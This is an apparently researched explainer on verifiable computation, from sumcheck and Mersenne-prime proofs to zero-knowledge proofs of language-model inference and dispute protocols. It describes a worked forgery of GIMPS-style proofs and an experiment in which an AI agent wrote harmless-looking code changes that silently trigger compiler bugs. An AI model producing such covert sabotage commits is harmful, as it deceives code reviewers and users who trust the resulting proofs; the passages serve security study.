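The cheating prover had to send another false polynomial for b, because the true one's values would have added up to 42 and the verifier needed 47. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which a false polynomial agrees with the true one. The polynomials here are straight lines, which cross at most once, so the chance is at most one in 101 in each round and 3 per cent overall. With a modulus near 2^64, the chance is negligible.

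With 30 variables, the prover adds more than a billion values, while the verifier checks 30 short messages and computes one value of g. To apply this to a program, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum arrange the program's additions and multiplications in layers. Each value in a layer is a sum over values in the layer before it, so the sumcheck protocol can turn a claim about the output into a claim about the previous layer. The verifier repeats this until it reaches the input, which it already has.

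### From a conversation to one short message

The verifier must pick each number after it receives the polynomial. If the cheat in the example had known that the verifier would substitute 0 for a, it could have sent 9a + 2 instead of 8a + 2 without being caught, because both equal 2 when a is 0.

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to do without the verifier's questions. The prover computes each "random" number itself, as a hash of everything it has sent so far. If the prover changes a polynomial, the hash changes unpredictably, so it can't choose the polynomial to suit the number. The verifier recomputes the hashes and checks everything else as before. The proof is then a single message, which anyone can check later.

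The drawback of non-interactive proofs is that a cheating prover can test false proofs in private until one passes. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of passing, a few dozen attempts might be enough. Non-interactive proofs therefore need a far smaller chance of error than interactive ones.

When the evidence is too long to send, for example because it records every step of a computation, the prover can send a commitment instead. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short value is left. A hash of that value determines which entries the prover must reveal. For a record with a billion entries, showing that a revealed entry belongs to the commitment takes about 30 hashes. The prover must first encode the record so that one false step affects many entries, as with Maverick's error-correcting code. Otherwise, the revealed entries would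 probably not include the error. Joe Kilian and Micali developed this approach in the early 1990s. Short one-message arguments are now often called SNARKs.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. The sumcheck protocol doesn't have this property by itself, since 8a + 2 reveals something about g, but the prover can hide this by mixing in random values. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) mentions that Google used a zero-knowledge proof to back its claims about the quantum computing resources needed to break a common kind of encryption, without disclosing its improved designs.

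Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets. It doesn't make a proof more sound, and it leaves the verifier with less evidence if something turns out to be wrong.

### How GIMPS stopped running every test twice

General-purpose proofs require a lot of extra work from the prover, but some computations are regular enough for a method that requires much less. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer project that began in 1996, uses such a method in its search for primes of the form N = 2^p − 1. In October 2024, it announced a record prime with 41,024,320 digits.

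To test such a number, N = 2^p − 1, a computer starts with 3 and squares it p times, keeping only the remainder after division by N, according to the documentation of *PRPLL*, a program that runs the test on graphics cards. If N is prime, the result is 9. By Fermat's little theorem, 3^(N−1) is then 1 modulo N, so 3^(N+1), the number the squarings compute, is 9. For N = 31, the five squarings give 9, 19, 20, 28 and 9. Any other result means that N isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor that someone else could check.

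For almost 25 years, GIMPS therefore ran each test on a second computer, usually about eight years after the first. Since 2018, a separate check on the volunteer's machine has caught nearly all hardware errors, but GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy* explains that the second run was still necessary to guard against program errors and forged results.

In September 2020, GIMPS began replacing the second run with a proof of exponentiation, based on a protocol by Krzysztof Pietrzak. Suppose the prover claims that squaring x a total of T times gives y, or x^(2^T) = y, modulo N. The proof goes like this:

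1. The prover sends the midpoint m, the value after T/2 squarings. There are now two claims, that x leads to m and that m leads to y, each in T/2 squarings.
2. The verifier picks a random number r. Raising the first claim to the power r and multiplying it by the second gives a single claim, (x^r m)^(2^(T/2)) = m^r y.
3. They repeat this until few enough squarings are left for the verifier to do them itself.

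For example, if the modulus is 97, the prover might claim that squaring 28 four times gives 96. The values are 28, 8, 64, 22 and 96, so m, the value after two squarings, is 64. If r is 3, then 28³ × 64 is 77 and 64³ × 96 is 47, both modulo 97. The verifier squares 77 twice, gets 12 and then 47, and accepts because the result matches. This saves no work with only four squarings, but GIMPS tests involve hundreds of millions.

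GIMPS uses hashes to choose r, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone. According to GIMPS's *PrimeNet Exponent Status*, a volunteer tested 2^332,196,577 − 1, a number with just over 100 million digits, on 7 December 2025, and another volunteer certified the proof two days later. The proof had a "proof power" of 7, meaning seven halvings, so the second volunteer had to do about 2.6 million squarings instead of 332 million. According to GIMPS's glossary, each further halving would halve that work again but double the disk space the first volunteer needed. GIMPS says that checking generally takes about 0.5 per cent of the work of a second test and is over 100 times faster.

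The proofs save GIMPS work when a test finds that a number is not prime, which is the usual result. If a test indicates that a number is prime, GIMPS still repeats the work, but this happens so rarely that it adds little to the total. Before announcing the 2024 record prime, the project confirmed it with several programs on different hardware.

PrimeGrid, another volunteer project, uses similar proofs. *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme* (Li and Gallot, 2022) extended the method to calculations that include operations other than squaring, which doubled the speed of one of PrimeGrid's searches.

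### A forged proof that a prime is composite

*Certifying Giant Nonprimes* (Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, 2023) shows how to fake the proof that GIMPS describes on its mathematics page as one that "cannot be faked". The attack is on Proth numbers, which have the form k × 2^n + 1, with k odd and less than 2^n. PrimeGrid searches these numbers for primes.

The calculation above is a primality test for 97, which is 3 × 2^5 + 1. The starting value, 28, is 5³ modulo 97. The final value, 96, is congruent to −1 modulo 97, so 97 is prime by Proth's theorem.

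Suppose a malicious volunteer wants the project to discard 97. The volunteer claims that the final value is 1 instead of −1, and sends −64, or 33 modulo 97, as the midpoint. If r is 3, then 28³ × 33 is 20 and 33³ × 1 is 47, so the remaining claim is that squaring 20 twice gives 47. This is true, because 20² is 12 and 12² is 47, so the verifier accepts the false original claim.

The two false signs cancel whenever r is odd. If r is even, the claim stays false, and the volunteer repeats the trick in the next round. The verifier rejects the proof only if every r is even. For the largest Proth prime known at the time, the forgery would fail about once in 31 million attempts. The algebra is the same for a Mersenne prime, so without an extra safeguard, a volunteer could make a verifier accept −9 in place of 9.

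Pietrzak's security proof in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions* doesn't cover this situation. Pietrzak was designing a deliberately slow calculation for a blockchain, with a modulus whose factors the prover doesn't know. Li and Gallot note that the original guarantee applied to a modulus that is the product of two primes of a special kind. For other moduli, they assume that nobody can find a low-order number, meaning one that gives 1 when multiplied by itself a few times. If the modulus N is prime, anyone can find such a number, −1, so the guarantee doesn't hold in the case where a false "not prime" result would make the project miss a discovery.

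According to Hoffmann and colleagues, people at GIMPS and PrimeGrid knew about the weakness and used the proofs more or less as a checksum against accidental errors. The proofs work well for that, because a failing memory chip is very unlikely to change the final value and the midpoints in a way that passes the check. The attack doesn't help a client trying to skip work, because finding the midpoints requires nearly all the squarings. But it could help a saboteur, or a volunteer who wanted to hide a prime and announce it later. The project lost some protection against forged results when it replaced the second test with proofs.

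Hoffmann and colleagues also designed a sound version for Proth numbers. When the claimed result might differ from the true one by a factor of low order, the prover gives a proof for an earlier value instead, and the verifier does the last squarings itself. In the example, the prover could prove that the value after two squarings is 64, and the verifier would square it twice to get 96. Changing 96 to 1 directly takes only a factor of −1, which has order 2, but to make the verifier get 1, the prover would have to multiply 64 by a factor of order 8. Each squaring the verifier takes over doubles the order of the factor needed to cheat, which lowers the chance that the errors cancel out. In practice, the verifier takes over about 2,000 squarings.

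The extra protection adds little computation or data. For the largest Proth prime then known, a verifier would do about 10,000 multiplications instead of 6,000, while repeating the test would take 31 million. The proof would grow from 98 megabytes to 102. The method can only certify that a Proth number isn't prime, and Hoffmann and colleagues left Mersenne numbers, the kind that GIMPS tests, as an open problem.

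No number of honest results would have revealed this gap, because honest proofs pass whether or not it exists. Someone had to compare the moduli in Pietrzak's theorem with those the projects used to find it. Any claim that a result comes with a proof likewise depends on exactly what the theorem covers, including which inputs and what kind of cheating.

### A valid proof of the wrong program

A valid proof doesn't show that the input was genuine. In an age check, for example, the input could be a stored photo. The proof also doesn't show that f is the right program. If a betting company draws its border in the wrong place, customers can correctly prove that they are inside it.

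A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) lets developers write f as an ordinary program, usually in Rust, and proves that a simulated processor ran the compiled version correctly. The proof doesn't cover the source code, so if a compiler bug changes what a well-written program does, the zkVM produces a valid proof of the wrong computation.

Tan and colleagues tested 88 known compiler bugs on two zkVMs, SP1 and Jolt. 48 of the bugs made a test program give a wrong output on SP1, and 46 did on Jolt. Existing programs seldom trigger these bugs by accident. For 13 programs from popular projects, the faulty and repaired compilers produced identical files in 447 of 552 cases, and testing showed no difference in behaviour in the other 105.

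An attacker who can contribute code is a bigger danger. The researchers asked an AI agent to write changes that look like harmless improvements but trigger a known bug. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. One change was to a program that edits signed photos and proves that it made the listed edits. The new source code is correct, so reviewers who read only the source would find nothing wrong. But the compiled program leaves a photo unchanged when asked to darken it by exactly 128 brightness levels, and SP1 would prove that the unchanged photo is the darkened one.

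### Bugs in the proof itself

Proof systems check polynomial equations, so someone has to translate the program into equations. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) explains that if the equations don't match the computation, a prover may be able to pass off a false statement as true. In Prio, for example, if a programmer leaves out the equation that forces each digit to be 0 or 1, a client can use 5,000 as a digit and still satisfy all the remaining equations.

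An error of this general kind affected Zcash, a digital currency whose users can attach zero-knowledge proofs to payments to keep the details private. In May 2026 Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found that the equations for Orchard, one of Zcash's private payment systems, didn't fully constrain one part of a calculation. Hornby used the flaw to create unlimited counterfeit coins on a test network. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) disclosed in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that the flaw had been there since May 2022. Developers fixed it within days of its discovery.

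Because the payments are private, cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone had already exploited the flaw. Wilcox and colleagues think it unlikely, partly because expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years. That may well be right, but the proofs were supposed to make it unnecessary to judge what attackers could find. Hornby found the flaw with the help of an AI model released the day before. Wilcox and colleagues proposed moving the coins to a new system and counting them as they left the old one, so that no more could be withdrawn than had gone in. The replacement, Ironwood, followed about 60 days after the flaw came to light, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*.

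The software that checks the equations can have a bug even when the equations are correct. In September 2026 the payment protocol Payy lost about $1.9 million to a forged withdrawal. Tan and colleagues report that Payy's own equations were correct and that the bug was in the underlying proof system.

Libraries are another weak point. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a critical bug in a library for OpenVM, a zkVM. The library let the prover supply a value to speed up a calculation but didn't check it thoroughly enough, so a malicious prover could make false equations pass. The proof system worked correctly, and the bug affected only programs that used the library.

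Researchers keep finding such errors when they look for them systematically. Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025) automatically tested six zkVMs in *Arguzz* and found eleven bugs in three of them. These kinds of bugs can make a zkVM accept false results or reject correct ones. One bug earned a $50,000 reward, although experts had already audited the software. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 more findings, all of which the developers have confirmed and fixed.

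Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that the equations are right, should find more of these errors than testing can, but the proof has to be about the equations actually used. For Orchard, the security company zkSecurity used language models to translate the equations into a form suitable for verification. The original hash component is unsound for an empty message, and the translation excluded this case by requiring messages to have at least one part. The flaw doesn't affect Orchard's main circuit, which never hashes an empty message. In *zcash orchard*, zkSecurity says that its process would very probably have exposed any flaw in the system as a whole, but it is now working on a mechanical check that the translation matches the original.

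### Clients that don't answer

Soundness limits which answers the verifier accepts, but it doesn't force a client to send one. A user who dislikes a result can withhold it, and the server can't tell whether the user did this or the device's battery died. GIMPS can reassign the number to another volunteer, and an age check can treat a missing answer as a failure.

If f uses random numbers and the client chooses them, the client can also cheat by running f repeatedly and sending a valid proof of the run it prefers. The server can prevent this by choosing the random numbers itself, or by deriving them from something the client committed to before it could know the numbers.

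## Proving what a neural network computed

In principle, general-purpose proofs work for any program, but they suit neural networks badly. A network does billions of approximate calculations, which a proof must express as exact equations between whole numbers.

Most research on this problem protects people who pay for answers from a hosted language model. The company that runs the model could secretly substitute a cheaper one, so the company is the prover here and its user is the verifier.

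### Rounding, curves and billions of intermediate values

Computers normally run neural networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and the total then rounds to 1,010. Graphics cards may change the order when they handle a different number of requests at once, so the same model can answer the same question differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result.

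Networks also use functions such as exponentials, which additions and multiplications can't reproduce exactly. The integer version reads their values from fixed tables, and the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in the tables.

The prover must also commit to the intermediate values, which far outnumber the words in the answer. To prove 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg's system Sable commits to 117 billion numbers and makes 108 billion table lookups.

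Graphics cards are also poorly suited to the arithmetic in these proofs. They are fastest at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but the proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits modulo a prime. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) notes that provers did not use the cards' specialised AI circuits until very recently.

### One layer, step by step

Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers. Each token enters a layer as a row of 5,120 whole numbers and leaves as a new row of the same length. Sable proves a layer roughly like this:

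| Step | What the integer model does | How the proof covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the row | Rounds its numbers to between −127 and 127 and rescales them | Checks on remainders, and a table of inverse square roots |
| Compare tokens | Multiplies the row by weight matrices, then scores how relevant each earlier token is | Sumcheck |
| Turn scores into shares | Takes exponentials and divides by their total | Tables of exponentials and reciprocals |
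| Mix in earlier tokens | Averages their values by share, multiplies by a matrix and adds the result to the row | Sumcheck and remainders |
| Transform the row | Multiplies by two wide matrices, bends one result with a curve called SiLU, and multiplies the two together | Sumcheck and a table for SiLU |
| Finish | Multiplies by a last matrix and adds the result to the row | Sumcheck and remainders |

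The rounding steps need the most care. Suppose the model has to divide 50 by 8 and round to the nearest whole number, which gives 6. The prover commits to 6, and the verifier adds half of 8 to 50 and subtracts 8 × 6. The remainder is 54 − 48 = 6, which passes because it is in a table of the numbers 0 to 7. If the prover claims 7, the remainder is −2, which isn't in the table.

But this arithmetic is modulo a prime. With a modulus of 101, a prover could claim that the answer is 19, because the remainder would be 54 − 8 × 19 = −98, which equals 3 modulo 101 and passes. To prevent this, the proof must also show that the answer is small enough that neither side of the equation wraps around. If the answer can be at most 10, only 6 passes. Sable needs such limits throughout, because its prime is about two billion and some sums in the model reach half a billion. When Solberg removed one limit from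 both the prover and the verifier, a forged rescaling step passed.

The model subtracts each token's score from the highest score and looks up the difference in a table of exponentials to get the token's weight. The highest-scoring token gets 1,024, and one that should have 2.718 times less weight gets 377. The prover must state the highest score. If it states one that is too low, some differences will be negative, and the table has no entries for those. It can't state one that is too high because it must point to a token with that score.

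The lookup method counts how often each pair occurs, and these counts are also modulo the prime. If the number of times a false pair occurred equaled the prime, its count would be zero. This could happen with 108 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into 103 batches, each with fewer lookups than the prime.

The proof works backwards from the token the model produced, turning each claim about a layer's output into claims about that layer's input and weights. The first layer's input is the prompt, which the verifier has, so it can check that claim directly. It checks the claims about the weights against a commitment that the company published in advance, so it doesn't need the weights.

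### The cost in 2024 and 2026

The systems in the table ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different claims.

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics card | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Server without a graphics card | 2.9 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | One H100 graphics card | 110 |
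| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics card | 44 |

zkLLM took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Sable takes 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens with a larger model. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast, depending on the length and number of texts. Part of the gain comes from a newer card with 3.5 times as many cores, and zkLLM does the extra work of hiding the weights.

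Sable's proof costs about 6 cents at $2.50 an hour for the card. Producing the proof takes 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Solberg's integer software (41 times for a text of 16,384 tokens), and about 90 times as long as with ordinary 8-bit serving software. The proof is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public, because each proof reveals a few values from the encoded weights. About 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them. Solberg plans to add a second proof that the first is valid, but has built only parts of it so far. This should make the final proof much smaller and keep the weights secret.

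FlashProve, which Anthropic and its collaborators released as a prototype in November 2026, hides the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. The company must first commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and must make a new commitment after about 16 million requests. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much graphics-card time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

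FlashProve's claim is narrower than Sable's. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, and by default each proof covers only the token that follows the text. Solberg points out that it doesn't check random sampling, and that if a company cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Sable's proof covers every generated token, the rule for stopping, and the random choices, which depend on a number the user supplies.

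According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model, a task that would take about nine seconds at FlashProve's speed. Infobae also mentions the company Attestable, which reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with another model but hasn't published its code.

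FlashProve's developers tried to avoid the kind of programming errors that have undermined other proof systems. They proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in the same language. The fast verifier for everyday use has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

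### The price of exactness

The integer version of a model differs slightly from the original. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original and with FP8, a common 8-bit format. Agreement is how often each version's most likely next token matched the original's on a set of Wikipedia articles. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

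| Version | Agreement with original | MMLU score | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer version predicts a different word from the original at nearly 14 per cent of positions but loses only 1.4 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K. Many of these differences probably occur where several words would fit about equally well. The integer version predicts the actual next word in the articles 60.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.0 per cent for the original.

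The damage is sometimes harder to measure. The integer version of Qwen3-32B scored 1.7 points lower than the original on GSM8K, mostly because the style of its answers changed. It began 527 of its 1,319 answers with informal step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the original, and answers in that style were wrong more often.

Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the values the model compares when it scores earlier tokens removed 37 per cent of Qwen2.5-32B's loss in predicting text. Solberg estimates that proving the 12-bit version would take 30 to 68 per cent longer.

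Because of these differences, a company can't serve the ordinary model and attach a proof about the integer one. If disagreements occurred independently at 13.7 per cent of positions, fewer than one in a thousand 50-token replies would match at every position. FlashProve has the same problem. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 stored replies from an ordinary floating-point model matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

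FlashProve can instead accept tokens that are near the top of the integer model's list. This lets more honest replies pass, but also gives a dishonest company some freedom to choose tokens. The stricter solution is to serve the integer model itself. Solberg's software does this about as fast as FP8 for one user, and at 79 per cent of the FP8 speed for 32 users at once. The user then gets a proof about the model that answered, but has to judge that model by its own test results, because the proof does not show how closely it resembles the original.

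### Checking only part of the computation

Sable's proof limits the chance of successful cheating to about 2^−103 per attempt, assuming its hash function is secure. Several systems provide a weaker guarantee to reduce work or keep the original floating-point model.

Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), an independent project despite its name, does both. The company runs its ordinary model and commits to the intermediate values. A hash then picks random blocks of the computation, and the company proves that each is correct within a small rounding tolerance. In the paper, none of 1.85 million honestly computed matrix-multiplication blocks failed, nor did any of 1.96 million rows from other steps.

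If at least half the work is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most 2^−105. A company could alter its records slightly and try again with new samples, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts. The total chance of escaping detection is then about 2^−41, or less than one in a trillion.

This guarantee doesn't cover a company that gets slightly less than half the work wrong. If 1 per cent is wrong, 105 samples miss it 35 per cent of the time, so the company needs only a few attempts to get past the checks. Extending the guarantee to cases where a tenth of the work is wrong takes 691 samples in each of three groups instead of 105, and 6.6 times as much proving. Song argues, plausibly for lazy companies, that realistic ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model, make most of the computation wrong. Song also describes an attack outside the guarantee that sets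 the values for earlier tokens to zero in the upper layers. In an 80-layer model, this could save about 70 per cent of the work of reading a prompt, while only 4 per cent of the work might count as wrong under the checks. Nobody has measured how much the attack would harm the answers.

Even with sampling, this system still takes a lot of computation. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a large graphics card, and that run used fewer samples than the full guarantee requires.

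*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples whole layers of an integer model. Its tests range from GPT-2 to a single run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Suppose a model has 80 layers and the prover must prove eight, chosen at random after it has committed to the output of every layer. The sample misses every false layer about once in 380 attempts if half the layers are false, but 90 per cent of the time if only one is. In general, when the prover must prove k of L layers, a single false layer goes undetected with probability 1 − k/L.

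These figures also assume that the prover can't influence which layers are checked. In the paper's main tests, that choice depends only on the prover's own records, so a dishonest prover could keep changing harmless details in them until the check missed the false layer. Basing the choice on public random numbers that the prover can't predict or control would prevent this, and the paper tests that method separately.

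*NanoZK* (2026) also gives each layer its own proof and uses hashes to show that the output of one layer is the input of the next, so several machines can work on the proofs at the same time. For a model with 12 layers, checking all the proofs one after another takes about 22 milliseconds. If the verifier checks every layer, the chance that a wrong result goes undetected is only the small error probability of the proofs themselves, but the prover has to prove every layer.

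*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes much less computation and doesn't prove the arithmetic. The company commits to all of the network's activations, the values its neurons produce, and then reveals those along a path through the network. The user checks the revealed values against the commitment. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds. The revealed data take up about 1.7 MB, compared with 0.18 MB for the zkLLM proof.

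This method's security depends on separability, the assumption that a different model produces clearly different activations. If a fraction d of the values is wrong, k independent random checks miss all of them with probability (1 − d)^k, which is about one in 38,000 for d = 0.1 and k = 100. But if someone falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path that passes through one neuron in that layer misses it 99.98 per cent of the time.

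### Proofs of training

Proving a training step takes more work than proving a model's answer to a question, because the proof must also cover how the model's errors change its parameters. Xia and colleagues report results for a system called VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof of one step uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, which fits on an 80 GB card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

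If the same ratio held on a phone, a federated learning client that trained for one minute would need about 17 hours to prove the computation. That would rule out routine proofs for most phones, even though their models are much smaller. A group of hospitals with a few large servers might find the delay acceptable.

Such a proof would stop free-riders, and clients that scale up their updates to replace the shared model. It wouldn't stop a client that trains correctly on false examples, and neither would OPFL's replayed training steps.

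A more limited proof may be more useful to a federated system. VeriDP, another system in Xia and colleagues' survey, lets a client prove that it limited the influence of each training example, including any false ones, and added the agreed privacy noise. On one processor core, the proof takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. Memory is the main constraint, but a client with enough of it would need between 3 and 71 minutes for one pass through 500 examples.

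Another option is to prove a property of the finished model rather than how it was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The work required doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input, the proof takes 131 seconds on an A100. For the smaller models tested, the probability that the random checks would miss a false claim is below 2^−209. A model with a backdoor can still pass unless the auditor chooses an input that triggers it.

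### When the prover is a phone or a home computer

The timings for language models come from large servers and graphics cards, but a phone's classifier needs much less computation. The zkGPT system proves a run of GPT-2, probably for 32 tokens, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server. That run takes roughly four billion multiplications, while a small image classifier might need 300 million for one photo. If the proving time fell in proportion, the same server would need less than two seconds. A phone would be slower and has less memory, but a proof in under a minute seems possible.

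The operator of a hosted service mainly wants to protect the model's weights. On a phone, the classifier's weights are already in the app, where the phone's owner can usually copy them, but the photo has to stay secret. A proof like Sable's would be unsuitable even for a small model, because it reveals information about the intermediate values and so about the photo.

If the server had the photo, it could run a small classifier itself with less computation than it would need to check most proofs. The main reason to ask for a proof is to let the photo stay on the phone.

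Checking a sample of the steps works best against a company that wants to skip much of the computation, but a phone's owner may be willing to do all of it and change only one result. A fifteen-year-old could run the first ten layers of an age classifier on a live picture, replace their output with the values from a photo of an uncle, and run the remaining layers correctly. If the classifier has 20 layers and the server checks two at random, the server will miss the one false step 90 per cent of the time.

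A full proof would detect this. But unless the proof also covers a signature from the camera, the fifteen-year-old could still give the classifier the uncle's photo from the start.

Proof is also impossible for some inputs, because Sable's integer model is undefined if certain intermediate values grow too large. This didn't happen in any of Solberg's tests, which included millions of tokens of ordinary text. If a company claims that it couldn't produce a proof, a user of an open hosted model can check by running the integer version. A server can't check the same claim from a phone if the phone never sends it the photo.

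Home computers are more powerful, but most still can't produce the largest proofs. Sable's 4,096-token proof needs 37 GiB of graphics card memory and 101 GiB of system memory. Song's earlier experiments used a gaming card with 16 GB of memory to prove the computation of the 0.6-billion-parameter model.

A volunteer project would seldom want a proof, even where a home computer can produce one. Repeating a job on a second computer doubles the work, while Sable's proof multiplies it by about 50. With the same computing power, the project could give the job to dozens of volunteers and compare their answers. The proof is worth the extra computation mainly when the project can't find a second computer that it trusts to be independent of the first, or when people outside the project need to check the result later.

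## Re-running a model to settle doubts and disputes

If two clients return different answers to the same job, the server can find the step where their computations diverge and recompute only that step, instead of taking a vote as BOINC does. The server can then identify the correct answer as long as one client is honest, no matter how many are dishonest.

### Searching for the disputed step

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, described a general method of this kind, refereed delegation, and built a prototype for Windows programs. Suppose a job takes 2^20 steps, or 1,048,576. Two clients start from the same state (the contents of the program's memory) but report different final states. The server acts as the referee:

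1. It asks both clients for a hash of the state after step 524,288, the halfway point.
2. If the hashes match, the dispute must lie in the second half. If they differ, the server searches the first half.
3. It keeps halving the disputed stretch. After 20 rounds, one step is left. The clients agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
4. The server carries out that step itself and rejects the client whose result is wrong.

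Either client can supply the data the step needs, because the server can check it against the hash both clients accepted. A dishonest client can send any hashes during the search, but at some step it must move from a state the honest client accepts to one the honest client rejects.

The method assumes that at least one client is honest and stays to answer the server's questions. If both clients return the same false answer, there is no dispute and the server accepts it. If they return different false answers, the server may expose one and accept the other. Suppose a fifth of all clients are dishonest and collude, and the server picks two at random for each job. Both clients will then be dishonest in 4 per cent of jobs. Using four clients per job reduces the share with only dishonest clients to 0.16 per cent, but doubles the work.

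Some blockchains use a variant in which one client posts a result and anyone may challenge it. The result becomes final only when the challenge period ends. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) notes that this period often lasts several days, because an attacker or a congested network might delay an honest challenger.

### Why honest machines disagree

Refereed delegation works only if honest clients always compute identical states. With neural networks, honest clients often don't, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the graphics card, the software and the number of other requests. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1 when computed from left to right, but 0 if the computer adds the last two numbers first, because rounding removes the 1.

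Even a tiny difference changes the hash completely. Two honest clients would therefore end up in dispute, and the server would reject whichever one had added the numbers in a different order than the server did.

The differences can also grow until they change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by He at Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though it always chose the most likely next token.

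### Making every machine round the same way

The direct remedy is to fix the order of the additions. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with RepOps, a library that gives identical floating-point results on different graphics cards. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps can compute many entries at once while adding the terms of each one in a fixed order. BOINC's practice of comparing only similar machines also helps, and integer models like Solberg's remove the problem.

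This leaves some of the card's processors idle. The table compares RepOps with ordinary software on the same card.

| Task | Graphics card | Extra time with RepOps |
|---|---|---|
| Running Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
| Training Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | 67% |
| Running Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | 126% |
| Training Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | 374% |

For Llama-8B, two clients that both use RepOps therefore do about four times the work of one ordinary run, which is far less than Sable's proofs require. But RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one card per client. Many services use 16-bit or smaller numbers to save time and memory, so their overhead would be higher than the table shows.

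Verde, the dispute protocol built on this library, adapts refereed delegation to training. Hashing the full state after every training step would be slow (about 15 seconds per hash for Llama-8B on a laptop-class processor), so clients save only a few checkpoints. In a dispute, they rerun the steps between two checkpoints and save more closely spaced ones. With 20 checkpoints per round, a search through 2^20 training steps takes five rounds instead of 20, and each client repeats less than 6 per cent of its work. With 100 checkpoints, each client repeats about 1 per cent but needs a few terabytes of storage.

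One training step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee, so Verde continues the search inside the step until it reaches a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. If the clients disagree about which operation comes next or about its inputs, the referee can resolve the dispute from the program and the earlier hashes. It has to run the operation itself only if the clients agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

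Another approach, from He's group, uses "batch-invariant" software, whose results don't depend on how many requests the card handles at once. A checker with the same card and software can then require an exact match. This works better for a company checking its own data centre than for a network of strangers with different cards.

### Accepting answers that are close enough

The alternative is to let clients use ordinary software and accept small differences. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the client takes the 128 largest values from the model's final layer once every 32 tokens and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. It uses the largest values because they are the least sensitive to rounding. The checker then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values. Checking is much faster than generating the text because the model can process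 all the tokens together instead of one after another.

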